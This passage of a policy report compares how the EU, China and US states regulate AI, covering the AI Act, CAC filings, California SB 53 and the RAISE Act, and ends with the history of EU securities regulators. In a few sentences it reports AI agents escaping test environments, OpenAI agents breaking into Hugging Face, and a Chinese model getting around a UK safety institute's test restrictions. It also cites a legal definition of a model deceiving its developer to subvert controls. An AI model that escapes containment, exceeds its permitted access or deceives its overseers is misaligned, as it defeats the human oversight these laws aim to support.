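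On 6 November the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). They had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It had not yet fined either company.

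Any case would test the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these incidents, because the agents were being tested when they escaped. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Act's text partly supports the Commission, because it requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from "development" as well as from sale and use. Judges may still find the Commission's reading unconvincing. If they do, the EU's regulator will be unable to act at some of the most dangerous moments before a model's release.

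The requests have also shown that a power to compel information is limited by what companies know. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told ECO and other journalists that companies had filed incident reports as the Act requires, but sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission learned of some cases from the press. An evaluation under Article 92 might uncover some of the facts that companies do not have.

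That would take skilled people. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, while AISI, which has no power over companies, has more than twice as many technical staff. The signatories of an open letter, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They urge the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, and they want the Commission to use its full range of powers, including fines and removal from the market.

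The Commission has reasons to hesitate before using its powers. Soares (2026) writes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Even a regulator that can act by law without a company's goodwill may still need the company's government to tolerate its decisions.

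### What the Omnibus delayed

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission's official reason was that the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight national governments had notified the Commission of their central contact points for enforcement, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

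Politics had also changed. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. The New York Times reported that fears about competitiveness slowed the Act's implementation (cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after sexually explicit fakes made with its Grok tool appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Omnibus later added a ban on AI systems that generate such images without consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*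 (2026).

Legislators produced a working ban within a year of a scandal, while the high-risk rules will start more than six years after the Commission proposed them. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems that powers won without a crisis are fragile, because a ban on one disgusting product needs few technical standards and has hardly any respectable opponents, while the high-risk rules require thousands of businesses to document how their systems work. The Omnibus also left the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models on schedule, although no disaster had produced those either.

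### How anticipatory the Act really was

The AI Act's history only partly supports what Virkkunen said about the most advanced models when enforcement began. "Europe anticipated this development," she said, as quoted in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

By 2021 automated decisions had already done harm in Europe. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits, and had used a risk-scoring model in which Dutch citizenship was a factor. Families went into debt repaying money they had been entitled to. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

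The affair did not cause the proposal, since von der Leyen had made her promise 18 months earlier. The software was also only partly to blame, because officials had applied a harsh law that could make parents repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. But the affair gave members of the Parliament a vivid example when they argued for stronger safeguards. The final Act requires public bodies to assess the effect of many high-risk systems on people's rights before using them, and this requirement is at least partly a response to the affair.

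The powers over general-purpose models came closer to anticipating a disaster. ChatGPT's arrival had drawn enormous attention to AI but had not caused a disaster. European legislators were in roughly the same position as the invented legislator in the row for intense concern without a disaster, and they also chose binding powers. Someone who counted ChatGPT as the triggering event could move the AI Office into the reactive group in the earlier tally, which would strengthen the pattern as much as moving atomic licensing does.

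The Omnibus postponed the rules that had the Dutch affair behind them, including the duty to assess effects on people's rights, which now starts in December 2027. It did not postpone the rules without a disaster behind them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if scandal made powers durable. Who has to comply may explain the difference better than whether a disaster came first. The high-risk rules fall on thousands of firms and public bodies across Europe, each with a government to complain to, while the strictest duties for general-purpose models fall on a handful of developers, most of them American.

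## How China regulated algorithms through an existing regulator

China had binding rules on recommendation algorithms in force by March 2022, more than two years before the EU's AI Act, although China's legislature has still not passed an AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, wrote the rules. It was created in 2014 and already licensed online news services and punished companies for what they published.

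### A regulator that already had power

The CAC punished a company over its algorithm before the agency had any rules on algorithms. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had a news app called Toutiao that used software to choose stories for each reader. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, rejected the idea that Toutiao needed an editor-in-chief. This alarmed the Communist Party, which had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story.

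*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that in December 2017 the CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers for spreading vulgar content and running a news platform without a permit. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised.

The CAC can also issue departmental rules, which bind companies without a vote in the legislature but must carry out existing laws. Article 1 of the 2023 rules on generative AI, translated in Digital Policy Alert's *China*, relies on laws about cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. Departmental rules can normally create only small fines, and the maximum under the recommendation rules is 100,000 yuan, or roughly $15,000. The CAC imposes larger penalties under the laws themselves. In July 2022, it fined the ride-hailing company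 Didi about $1.2 billion for breaching data and security laws.

Few people outside the party and government could have stopped the CAC. Chinese courts cannot annul a departmental rule, and companies cannot fund campaigns against politicians who support one. But the CAC had to bargain inside the government. According to Sheehan, it may consult more than 100 experts on a single regulation, and it circulates drafts among other agencies. For example, the market regulator probably asked for the ban on using algorithms for unfair competition, which appeared in the final recommendation rules when that agency co-signed them.

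The CAC acted early mainly because it didn't need a new statute. A statute has taken much longer, even in China. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would prepare a draft AI law. In July 2026 the economic planning agency was still talking about speeding up the process, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

### Five sets of rules

The CAC and other agencies regulated one use of AI at a time.

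| In force from | Subject | What prompted the rules | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | News apps like Toutiao, then anger over delivery drivers' conditions | File the algorithm, promote approved content, let users switch recommendations off, protect workers whose shifts an algorithm sets |
| 10 January 2023 | Synthetic media | Face-swapping videos and apps | Label content that could mislead, review prompts and outputs, remind users to get consent before editing someone's face |
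| 15 August 2023 | Generative AI | ChatGPT | Assess and file influential public services, improve training data, stop and report illegal content |
| 1 September 2025 | Labelling | The spread of realistic fakes | Put visible labels on AI content and hidden ones in its files |
| 15 July 2026 | Human-like AI services | Chatbots that act as companions | Manage safety from launch to shutdown, and generally keep users' conversations from third parties |

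None of these rules followed a disaster on the scale of Elixir Sulfanilamide, but the one protecting workers did follow deaths. In September 2020 a Chinese magazine described delivery drivers who ran red lights, sometimes fatally, to meet deadlines that an algorithm had set. Advisers who worked on the recommendation rules told Sheehan that the public outcry led to the worker protection.

The CAC's rules on synthetic media are an example of how it corrects itself. Its first rules, issued in November 2019, about two months after a popular face-swapping app caused an outcry, did not make clear which products needed labels. In a 2020 report, the company Tencent argued that the word "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology, and proposed the milder term "deep synthesis". Regulators adopted the term and defined it broadly enough to include AI-written text. Although Tencent wanted softer rules,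 its proposal may have helped to broaden their scope.

The CAC completed the new version on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Labels help people recognise a fake video but do little about a chatbot's false answers. The rules also covered only services that companies provided over the internet. Officials published another set of draft rules within five months.

This flexibility created confusion and paperwork for companies. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) reports that some had to make more than five filings for a single app. Early on, ByteDance's staff reportedly had to use metaphors to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. But the officials could reuse the same filing system for each new set of rules, and they learned about the technology by running the system.

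### How the generative AI rules became milder

The April 2023 draft made demands that no developer could meet, because language models learn from more text than anyone can fully check and sometimes invent facts. The final version, which the CAC and six other agencies issued that July, mostly replaced those guarantees with a duty to try. AGORA reproduces an English translation of the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

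| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of the output | Content must be "true and accurate" | Take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Services that need a security assessment | All those open to the public | Those that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
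| After a model produces banned content | Retrain it within three months | Retrain it, with no fixed deadline |
| New fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None, though existing laws still apply |

The final version also expressly exempted organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

Scholars and companies had argued openly about the draft, and the government wanted China to lead the world in AI as well as control what chatbots wrote. The industry won relief from technically impossible demands but not from political ones, such as the duty to uphold "core socialist values."

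### What happens when a company files

Apple has been through the process with Apple Intelligence, its AI features for phones and computers. Chinese regulators approved the service for iPhones in July 2026, and Shanghai's cyberspace office announced its registration for tablets and laptops on 9 November, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026), a bdnews24 story. Apple's file is private, but a company in its position goes through roughly these steps:

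1. The company works out which procedure applies. The duty to file covers public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials read this broadly, and the first filings under the recommendation rules included apps that suggest parenting tips. An app that only calls on another company's filed model needs a simpler local registration. Apple trained a model for China with the help of the Chinese company Alibaba, so it probably needed a full filing.
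2. It files twice, once with the central CAC for the algorithm and once with the provincial office for the generative AI service. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this "dual filing". The algorithm form asks which datasets the company used and requires a security self-assessment.
3. It tests the model. Under a draft standard of October 2023, less than 4% of each training dataset could be objectionable, and the model had to answer over 90% of sensitive prompts acceptably. The draft also limited how many sensitive questions the model could refuse, so a developer could not pass simply by making it silent.
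4. Officials question the company and can withhold acceptance until they are satisfied. In Beijing the average filing took two months by February 2026, after the city began giving companies individual guidance (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)).
5. Once the service is live, the company must display the model's name and filing number. App stores help with the checking. In November 2026 Apple added a page where developers can declare that their generative AI apps comply with Chinese rules, as TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports.
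6. If the service produces illegal content, the company must stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. Officials can inspect the service, demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms, order corrections and suspend it.

Legally, this is only a filing, and Chinese law does not let a departmental rule create a new licence. But Sheehan writes that regulators began treating the filing much like a licence in 2023, when they refused to accept some models until they thought the models were safe enough. The CAC was therefore in effect licensing models without formal authority to do so. A company could try to sue, but it needs the agency's goodwill for its other products.

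By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 applications, according to CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Cui (2025) reports only 64 filings by the end of 2023. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these totals are not a count of Chinese models or companies.

The CAC also enforces the rules after launch. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign it acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than six million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree. It has punished Jianying and Jimeng AI, two ByteDance products, for breaking the labelling rules (Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). But the campaign's totals are a poor measure of safety, because illegal information in China includes political speech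 that many other countries protect.

### What an existing regulator tends to look for

A government that uses an existing regulator avoids the years it might spend creating a new one, but the regulator is likely to look for the harms it already knows. Italy's data-protection authority treated ChatGPT as a privacy problem, while the CAC treated it as a problem of online content. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang conclude that the 2023 measures focus particularly on the safety and security of information. Sheehan likewise considers control of information the government's overriding goal, though he thinks many of the people who shape the rules also care about AI's social effects.

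The draft tests reflect that goal. A pass mark of 90% may be strict enough for answers about politics, but it would be far too low for chemical weapons, because a model that gave useful help in one attempt out of 20 would pass. The exemption for models not offered to the public leaves a larger gap, because an agent that escapes during testing may never have gone through a filing.

The CAC could act quickly because it lacked outside checks, but this also makes its powers easier to abuse. Sheehan observes that the rules protect Chinese citizens from companies but not from the party and the state. A democracy could copy the filing system for a different purpose, but it would probably want courts that could overrule the regulator, which would make the regulator somewhat slower.

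China's commerce ministry has also reused an existing power. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft that would add 40 technologies, including some AI models, to its export control list. It allowed a month for comments but made exporters register immediately, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls unprecedented for a draft. Within a week, a social media account linked to state television said that developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedure, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). These powers are also binding, but they mainly protect China's technological advantage.

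### China's frontier safety body can only advise

China launched its counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris. It is a network of existing research institutions and has no power to test a model without the developer's consent or to delay its release. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents it partly as a way for China to join international discussions, since the first network of national institutes had left China out. In *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), Singer, Elmgren and Guest expected it to face substantial challenges at home.

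The association fits the pattern of weak anticipatory bodies, but some of the proposed explanations do not fit it well. Chinese officials did not have to worry about a divided legislature or election spending by AI companies, yet they still gave the association no authority over developers. They may have been too unsure of the danger, or unwilling to slow the industry down. They also had less need for the association to have binding powers, because they could give any new duties to the CAC.

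### What changed for frontier risks in 2026

Chinese officials paid much more attention to loss of control in 2026. In May the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. It requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters story in The Standard. Officials would struggle to enforce this without defining what counts as good enough, and they have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

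In July state bodies were building a safety benchmark for large models, though the concerns Chen (2026) mentions in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* are data leaks and invented answers. In September the government published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (China Daily, 2026) describes as a set of principles. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, China's safety framework recognises that advanced AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Recognising these dangers does not by itself oblige developers to address them.

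Chinese models have already given officials a reason to go further. The Standard reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so the CAC cannot control copies abroad.

In November, officials said they were preparing safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, along with legislation on important uses of AI. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of news reports, gives no date for either. Mandatory standards for development could cover models that companies are still testing, which the 2023 measures do not.

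## What American states enacted without a disaster

China's internet regulator could extend its existing powers to AI, but no American state had a comparable regulator, so state legislators had to write each new power into a statute. Their choices show which powers politicians will grant when most of the harm they fear from AI hasn't happened. Three states have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report accidents, and one will also require outside audits. None of the laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

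### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The California legislature came closest to controlling model releases in August 2024, when it passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, so the bill did not amount to a licensing requirement, but the attorney general could have sued them.

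Wiener had already weakened the bill. Earlier drafts would have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, and made it perjury to lie in safety documents filed with it. He dropped both provisions that August, partly in response to Anthropic.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued in his veto message that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, since small specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill did not account for whether people used a system in risky settings. But he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

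A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It has the same 10²⁶ threshold and reserves most of its duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it also focuses on large models. Newsom's objection to that focus therefore can't fully explain the veto. The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) suggests that the strength of the duties mattered more.

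| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Install cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down fully | Nothing comparable, though the developer must describe its security practices |
| Release | Unlawful if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Lawful once the developer publishes a transparency report |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
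| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
| Court orders | The attorney general could seek an injunction | No such provision for safety violations |
| Changing the thresholds | A state agency could do it by regulation | A state department can only recommend changes |

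SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing, 100 times the maximum under SB 53.

SB 53 makes companies' own promises binding. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it, so long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. This gives the state some information about models before their release. The EU may struggle to get such information if its courts read the exemption for testing broadly.

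SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow. Most incidents count only if they cause death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so California may have had no right to a report unless that exception applied. A state that wanted to learn from near misses would need a broader definition of a reportable incident.

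Smaller developers of frontier models must report incidents too, but the civil penalty applies only to large ones.

### How New York's governor narrowed the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

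The amendments replaced most of the law with SB 53's wording, removed the ban, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The same law firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) had also described an annual independent audit, which the final law does not require.

In both states, legislators voted for stronger powers than the governor would accept. Governors may worry more about driving away an industry that pays a lot of tax. Legislators may also find it easier to vote for a strict bill when they expect the governor to soften it, so they might not have passed the same bill if their decision had been final.

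New York kept some powers that California lacks. The final text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the law and add reporting requirements. Large developers pay the law's administrative costs, which should make the office less dependent on annual budgets than the Office of Technology Assessment was.

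The law also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers details such as owners, addresses and contacts, and the office has no power under the law to reject a company because its model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Chinese officials turned a filing requirement into something like a licence by refusing to accept some models, but New York's office would have to defend a similar refusal in court.

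### What Illinois added, and what California did next

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026 by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to the software company Airia (2026). The bill largely follows the California and New York laws, but adds the first American requirement that large frontier developers undergo independent safety audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

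California's two laws of September 2026 regulate auditors instead of developers. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for recognising expert "independent verification organizations". From 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered people from conducting the AI audits it covers. But SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit, according to the bill's text as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

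| Law | Who is covered | Main duty | Enforcer and penalty | Start | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers using over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Similar, with incident reports in 72 hours and a disclosure statement | Attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million; state office, $1,000 a day for not filing | January 2027 | None |
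| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar, plus an annual independent audit | Attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027, audits from 2028 | None in published summaries |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want state recognition | Meet the state's criteria and report annually | Government Operations Agency, loss of recognition | January 2027, criteria due by January 2028 | None |
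| California AB 1405 | Auditors conducting covered AI audits | Register and remain independent | Same agency, removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general | January 2029 | None |

This account of the Illinois penalties relies on a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) gives 2028 as the date for the transparency reports as well as the audits.

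Illinois passed the strictest of these laws before the public knew about the July break-ins. After the break-ins became public, California signed the two laws that require nothing of developers. This is the reverse of what the pattern predicts, though legislators had introduced both California bills in early 2025, long before the break-ins. In November, the expert panel proposed that California create an emergency shutdown power, which no state had enacted.

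The states required companies to disclose information and authorized penalties for companies that withheld it or broke their own frameworks. New York also granted some power to set rules. Support for licensing was not really tested, because even SB 1047 did not propose it. Other laws may still let an attorney general sue for a court order to stop unlawful business conduct, but they would not give officials a general right to review models before release.

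Legislators avoided the cost of a new agency, and the argument over who would control it, by giving enforcement to an attorney general. An attorney general has lawyers and experience suing large companies, but usually few people who can test an AI model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits under their acts, so a victim cannot sue under the act if the attorney general does not act on a safety violation. Counting public bodies would miss most of this, because the states imposed binding duties without creating many new institutions.

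### Private auditors in place of an agency

Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they comply with the law's framework requirements, which gives private firms a job that an inspectorate might otherwise do. According to Carahsoft, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency agency and the attorney general. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document their safety processes to making them show that those processes work.

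This lets a state use expertise it would struggle to hire. It also gives the attorney general evidence that didn't come from the developer alone. But the auditor checks whether the company follows its framework, not whether the model is safe, so a company with undemanding promises may pass easily. A yearly audit also doesn't have to happen before each release. Financial auditors have more leverage because a company that cannot produce audited accounts may lose its stock-market listing.

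An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit than auditors under the usual system, in which factories hired their own.

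SB 813 forbids recognised organisations from accepting fees that depend on the result, but it lets the companies they assess pay them and does not assign auditors at random. AB 1405's independence rules weakened as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the official digest of the final law, on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

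Overseeing auditors also costs public money. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, and the upper figure equals CAISI's entire budget. Legislators dropped a more ambitious plan from SB 813, which in January 2026 would still have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The final law gives the work to an existing agency and calls for working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

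Companies may still volunteer for audits under SB 813 because a court can treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. If California later copied the Illinois requirement, it would already have a system for vetting the auditors.

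### Why large developers accepted disclosure

OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic said only that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. OpenAI and Meta welcomed the law afterwards, though OpenAI still preferred federal rules.

The cooperative explanation is that careful developers wanted their competitors to be careful too. SB 53's findings note that the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported enough. A company that spends time and money on safety has reason to worry that a rival will quietly stop doing so. A shared legal duty makes it harder for either company to abandon its published commitments without explanation.

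Self-interest would lead these companies to much the same position, since disclosure cost them little and supporting a mild law could weaken the case for a strict one. A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3%. Large companies facing the concentrated costs of regulation had much less reason to fight SB 53 than SB 1047.

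However, the theory that big companies want regulation to burden smaller rivals fits these laws poorly, because the revenue threshold exempts most start-ups from the costly duties. Support for disclosure also did not extend to every legislator who proposed it. OpenAI's president backed the committee that campaigned against the RAISE Act's sponsor.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override a state law by passing a conflicting one (pre-emption). In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year block on most state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband grants. The president cannot repeal a state law himself, so the Justice Department has to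 persuade a judge that the law breaches the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The National Law Review notes that Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after the order.

The Washington Examiner reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft, which would have blocked many state laws for three years. By December Trahan was reworking another version of their legislation, the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would override only state laws that were less strict than the federal law. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

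Trahan's change would make the federal law a floor rather than a ceiling, so Illinois could keep any requirement that went beyond it. If Congress instead set a ceiling without requiring audits, Illinois could lose its audits before the first one took place. By its own terms, SB 53 already gives way wherever federal law overrides it, and both it and the RAISE Act let state officials accept equivalent federal incident reporting. Although California doesn't want Congress to override its rules, SB 53 overrides local rules on catastrophic AI risk adopted since the start of 2025.

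None of these proposals to override the states had become federal law by 1 December 2026. Democrats had just won full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues thought the states might move faster than Congress. If several states require audits as Illinois does, but under different rules, developers will have a stronger commercial reason to accept a single federal law, even one that includes audits.

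## How some advisory bodies later gained binding powers

California's voluntary scheme for recognising safety auditors could be a first step towards compulsory audits, but legislators may decide that the voluntary scheme is enough. Bodies that only advise face the same uncertainty. Their supporters hope they will become regulators, while critics fear that legislators will settle for them instead of creating a regulator.

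A European committee of securities regulators gained binding powers after the 2008 financial crisis, and the EU's data-protection working party gained them without a comparable disaster. An American committee on gene splicing relied on the conditions attached to research grants to make its advice binding.

### Securities regulators before and after the financial crisis

The Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR) began work in June 2001. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 6 June 2001* (2001) describes it as an "independent advisory group" that would help the Commission prepare rules for securities markets. Every member state had to send a senior official from its securities regulator. Most of the people at CESR's meetings could therefore give orders to companies in their own countries, although CESR itself had no such power.

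CESR also wrote common standards, which national regulators could adopt or ignore. Maggetti and Gilardi (2011) found that regulators with more central positions in their European network adopted the standards more promptly, and that these regulators tended to come from countries with large financial industries.

The crisis exposed the weakness of this arrangement. National regulators rushed to restrict short selling, in which traders sell shares they don't own and hope to buy them back at a lower price. The de Larosière Group, experts whom the Commission had asked in November 2008 to propose reforms, concluded that CESR and its banking and insurance counterparts had been unable to agree on common measures because they had no legal power to make decisions. For the same reason, they had spent seven years giving advice without developing the attitude or procedures needed to act quickly in an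 emergency.

Even then, the Commission did not immediately give CESR more power. In January 2009, four months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Commission replaced CESR's founding decision. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 January 2009* (2009) still allowed only non-binding guidelines and voluntary mediation, because it completed a review begun before the worst of the crisis. A month later, the de Larosière Group proposed turning the three committees into authorities. EU leaders agreed in June 2009, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) replaced CESR in January 2011.

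The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1095/2010* (2010) gives the crisis as the main reason for the change and sets out ESMA's new powers:

- It drafts technical rules, which become binding once the Commission endorses them.
- It can settle certain disputes between national regulators with binding effect.
- It can tell national regulators what to do in an emergency, but only after the member governments have declared one.
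- If a national regulator breaks EU law, ESMA recommends a remedy and the Commission can follow with a formal opinion. If the regulator still does nothing, ESMA can give orders directly to the company concerned.
- It can temporarily prohibit some financial activities, in cases that other EU laws specify.

The regulation also anticipated that ESMA would supervise credit rating agencies itself, which it began to do later in 2011.

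Governments gave up less than this list suggests. The heads of the national regulators still make ESMA's main decisions, and a government can challenge certain decisions that would affect its public finances. Di Noia and Gargantini (2021), in *The European Securities and Markets Authority*, consider ESMA clearly more powerful than CESR, but write that cautious governments, regulators and companies prevented further centralisation. The crisis made stronger powers politically possible, but those powers might not have prevented it. The de Larosière Group had conceded that supervision was not one of the crisis's primary causes.

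### How advice on short selling became law

CESR's work on short selling continued after CESR became ESMA. In March 2010, CESR (2010) recommended that investors throughout Europe disclose their short positions, and announced that members with the necessary powers would begin introducing the rules immediately. Two days later, Germany's regulator issued a binding decree based on CESR's report, covering shares in ten financial companies, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Harmonized European Short Selling Disclosure Regime Proposed* (2010). The EU passed its own law in 2012, and Article 28 let ESMA restrict or ban short selling across the EU in exceptional circumstances.

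Britain, then an EU member, asked the Court of Justice to annul Article 28. It argued that the article gave ESMA too much political discretion, and that the EU could not use its power to harmonise the single market in this way. The Court has limited the delegation of discretionary powers since the 1958 *Meroni* case, and one of its legal advisers had recommended annulment.

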